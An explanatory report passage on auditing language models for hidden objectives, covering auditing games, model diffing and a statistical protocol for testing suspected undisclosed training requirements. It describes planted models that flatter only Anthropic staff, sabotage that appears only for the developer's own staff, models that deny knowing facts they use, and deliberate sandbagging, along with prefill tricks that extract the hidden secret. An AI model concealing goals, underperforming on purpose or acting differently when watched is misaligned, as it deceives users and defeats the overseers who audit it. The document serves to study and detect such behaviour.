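Some behaviours were easy to miss because they depended on who was asking. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When a tool made the models write users' messages, they wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the models treated such users, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Anthropic has also planted sabotage that appeared when its own staff used the model but generally not elsewhere. Comparing public chatbots' answers would probably not reveal such behaviour.

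Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One answered questions as though the user were female (or male, in another version) but denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller AI model then tried to guess the secret. When the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish, the guesser succeeded over 90% of the time in the first two cases but largely failed for the secret word. Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less.

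The prompting methods in these studies don't need access to the model's weights. But someone using a chatbot's website usually can't write the start of its reply or make it produce the user's next message, so the published success rates overstate how often ordinary users would succeed.

Success also depends on what the auditor already suspects. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested audits on models with a planted loyalty to a particular politician. Fixed sets of prompts detected nothing unless the auditor knew which politician the loyalty favoured, and even then they succeeded at most 17% of the time.

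Models that deliberately perform badly are also hard to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to distinguish them from normal models. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team classified only one of five correctly. Several methods looked promising afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues caution that these later results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

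### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Most of these audits examined one model at a time. An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Kocher and colleagues do this by giving both versions the same ordinary web text. At each position, both versions assign a score to every possible next token, and a higher score makes the token more probable. If s is the score for a token, the change is:

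change = s after fine-tuning − s before fine-tuning

The method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears on these lists across all the texts. With the suggested settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, a token can appear up to 30,000 times. A token that appears in lists from texts on unrelated subjects, such as football, cooking and law, probably reflects something the model learned in fine-tuning.

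On the replica of Marks and colleagues' model, the leading tokens included "chocolate", "decimal", "atomic" and "Kotlin", a programming language named in one of the biases. Kocher and colleagues could connect tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases. Spanish and other non-English text brought up colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish. But the researchers already had the list of biases, and some connections would have been hard to make without it. For example, few people would guess from the token "math" alone that it corresponds to a supposed preference for telling users that maths can be difficult.

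The method needs scores from both versions, so it can't be used on most commercial chatbots. Comparing only the text the two versions produce may still work. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model describing the differences between two models' outputs performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. An outsider could therefore save a chatbot's answers now and compare them with those of its next release.

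A difference between two versions of a model may come from the feature-finding tool adapting to new text rather than from the training itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control for this, in which researchers take a tool trained on the base model and train it further in three ways: on the base model processing the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model processing the old data, and on the fine-tuned model processing the fine-tuning data. Only features that appear in the last case alone are likely to come from fine-tuning.

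### Planted and real objectives

Planted objectives are probably easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually add them with brief training on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that such training leaves obvious traces in a model's internal activity, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A company would more likely mix examples of a required answer with millions of others, over several stages of training.

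Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an early version of their study, where two of the models had trained on little except the secret and methods that read internal activity worked unrealistically well. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations as secret ones. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) isolated the planted changes in ten models, but these models had also undergone narrow fine-tuning.

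*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes stricter standards for models with planted behaviours. These models should show the intended behaviour reliably, keep their general abilities, and produce text and internal activity without unrealistic signs of the extra training. According to the paper, Marks and colleagues reported only how often their model showed the behaviour.

A more basic difference is that someone planted exactly one objective in each test model and knows what it is. A commercial model may contain several real requirements, many accidental habits and no hidden rule. An auditor who finds a strange preference in it has no known answer to show whether that preference is a requirement or an accidental habit.

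### When every model follows the same rule

Auditing games also don't test comparisons between models from different companies, which are the comparisons outsiders most often make. A rule that applies to every model in the group doesn't make any of them stand out, as is also true in a survey of many models.

Suppose five companies' chatbots all add the same sentence to 90% of their answers about medicines because of one undisclosed rule. An auditor suspects companies A and B and uses the other three to estimate the baseline. Their chatbots also add the sentence 90% of the time, so the highest possible likelihood ratio for a source specific to A and B is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. If the auditor had used a model that isn't subject to the rule and adds the sentence only 2% of the time, the ratio would be 0.9/0.02, or 45.

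Adding more companies from the group only makes the misleading baseline more precise. The auditor needs a comparison from outside it, and every candidate has its own weakness:

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Post-training changed the answer | The developer may have followed the rule by filtering pretraining text, which would affect the base model too |
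| Older release | Something changed between the two dates | The developer probably changed many other things as well |
| Model from another jurisdiction | A local rule or local training text | Its developer may have distilled a model in the group, or may follow a different rule |
| Human answers | A tendency of chatbots, whatever its cause | Models agree more than people do even without a rule |

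Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, show how much the choice matters. Their method finds features in two models' internal activity and separates those specific to one model from those both share. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In Qwen, they found a feature that moved answers towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions when they strengthened it and away from them when they weakened it. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism.

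The researchers found a similar Communist Party feature when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. This confirmation is only partly independent, because DeepSeek had made that model from a Qwen3 model. If the researchers had compared the two Chinese models, their method would probably have classed the feature as shared, and someone looking only at differences would have missed it. Comparing two US models could have hidden the American feature in the same way.

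The second comparison also revealed an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. This feature looks more like the result of a company policy than a shared joke does. But most features specific to one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and the American feature appeared in only four of five runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the features came from deliberate training or from the data.

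### A protocol for one suspected requirement

In a hypothetical example, chatbots from companies A, B and C all avoid saying which US party has the better tax plan, often answering "it depends on your priorities". An auditor suspects that a confidential contract requires the companies to train them to do this.

1. The auditor fixes the question in advance: do these three models decline to choose more often than models whose developers could not have such a contract? Before sending any requests, the auditor writes 200 prompts, defines what counts as declining, and states which result would count against the suspicion. The conversations that first raised the suspicion cannot be part of the test.
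2. The auditor chooses controls. These include models D, E and F, of similar age and ability, from foreign developers that do not sell to the US government. Older releases of A, B and C help too, as does a base model if one of the companies has published it. The auditor also looks for signs that D, E or F learned from the suspected models.
3. The auditor measures the baseline. Suppose A, B and C decline 85% of the time on average, and D, E and F 60%. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three. Even if A, B and C had the three highest rates, that would happen by chance once in 20 times. Sending more prompts would not change this, but comparing five suspected models with five controls would reduce it to one in 252.
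4. The auditor varies one feature of the request and compares each model with itself, as Liu and colleagues did when they swapped the country. Here, the parties now belong to an invented country. The suspected models' rate falls from 85% to 50%, and the controls' from 60% to 52%. The difference between these changes is 35 − 8, or 27 percentage points. General caution about politics should affect both versions of the question, so it does not easily explain the gap. Web text might, since people argue about real parties more than invented ones.
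5. The auditor corrects for the number of phrases tried, not just the number reported.
6. The auditor searches laws, procurement terms and the companies' published rules for anything that predicts the result, and checks whether its date fits. If a public document requires the behaviour, the requirement exists but is not hidden. If no document does, a secret contract is still only one of the possible explanations.

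The fifth step is easy to neglect. Suppose the auditor also searches the answers for 1,000 phrases that A, B and C use more than the controls do, and counts any with a p-value below 0.05. If none of the differences is real, about 50 phrases will pass anyway:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

If 80 phrases pass, more than half may be false alarms. The expected number of false alarms is the same if the phrases tend to occur together, but the false alarms may then come in clusters that look like a pattern.

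The standard correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. Alternatively, the auditor can search half the prompts for promising phrases and test only the best ten on the other half, which requires a threshold of only 0.05/10, or 0.005. The auditor should still report that the search began with 1,000 phrases.

An auditor could test the protocol on planted models. A colleague would make three copies of an open model and train one to follow the suspected rule, one on company A's ordinary answers, and one on unrelated text. The auditor would then run the protocol without knowing which was which. If the first two copies gave the same result, the protocol could not distinguish a requirement from distillation. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a threshold set on familiar models can fail on others, as Rawat and colleagues found with unfamiliar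 teachers.

### What disclosure would add

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's template, released in July 2025, providers list the main public datasets and the web domains they collected the most content from. They also state whether they trained on text from other AI models and name any of those models that are on the market.

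These summaries could help an auditor rule out other explanations. If company B's summary listed A's model as a source of training text, distillation would become a much more likely explanation for their shared phrases. If both companies listed the same large dataset, researchers could search it for those phrases. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025, including the three that produced the atoms joke.

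The summaries are much less useful for finding a requirement because they describe where training text came from, not what a developer told its staff or contractors to write. A general description of private data could cover a thousand examples written to satisfy a contract without mentioning them.

Published behaviour documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, come closer to what the auditor needs because they let outsiders predict a model's answer before asking the question. When two companies' documents call for the same behaviour, the auditor doesn't need a hidden requirement to explain why their models' answers match. When a model consistently does something its developer's document advises against, such as flatly denying that it is conscious, the auditor can ask about that specific discrepancy. But these documents describe what the company intends,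 and training may produce something else. They also may not mention every contract or the wording of individual training examples.

Developers have reasons to keep such details private. Competitors could copy a dataset that was expensive to make. People looking for dangerous information could find gaps in the refusal rules if they knew the exact wording. A developer that knew an auditor's test questions could train its model to pass them. A contract may also contain a customer's confidential information. The AI Act's recitals address part of this concern by calling for broad summaries that protect trade secrets.

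These reasons are better grounds for withholding a dataset or a list of test questions than for concealing that a requirement exists. A company could disclose what behaviour is required, when the requirement took effect and whether it came from a law, a contract or company policy, without releasing any training examples. It could also let an independent auditor search those examples in confidence. In Marks and colleagues' game, all three teams with that kind of access found the objective.
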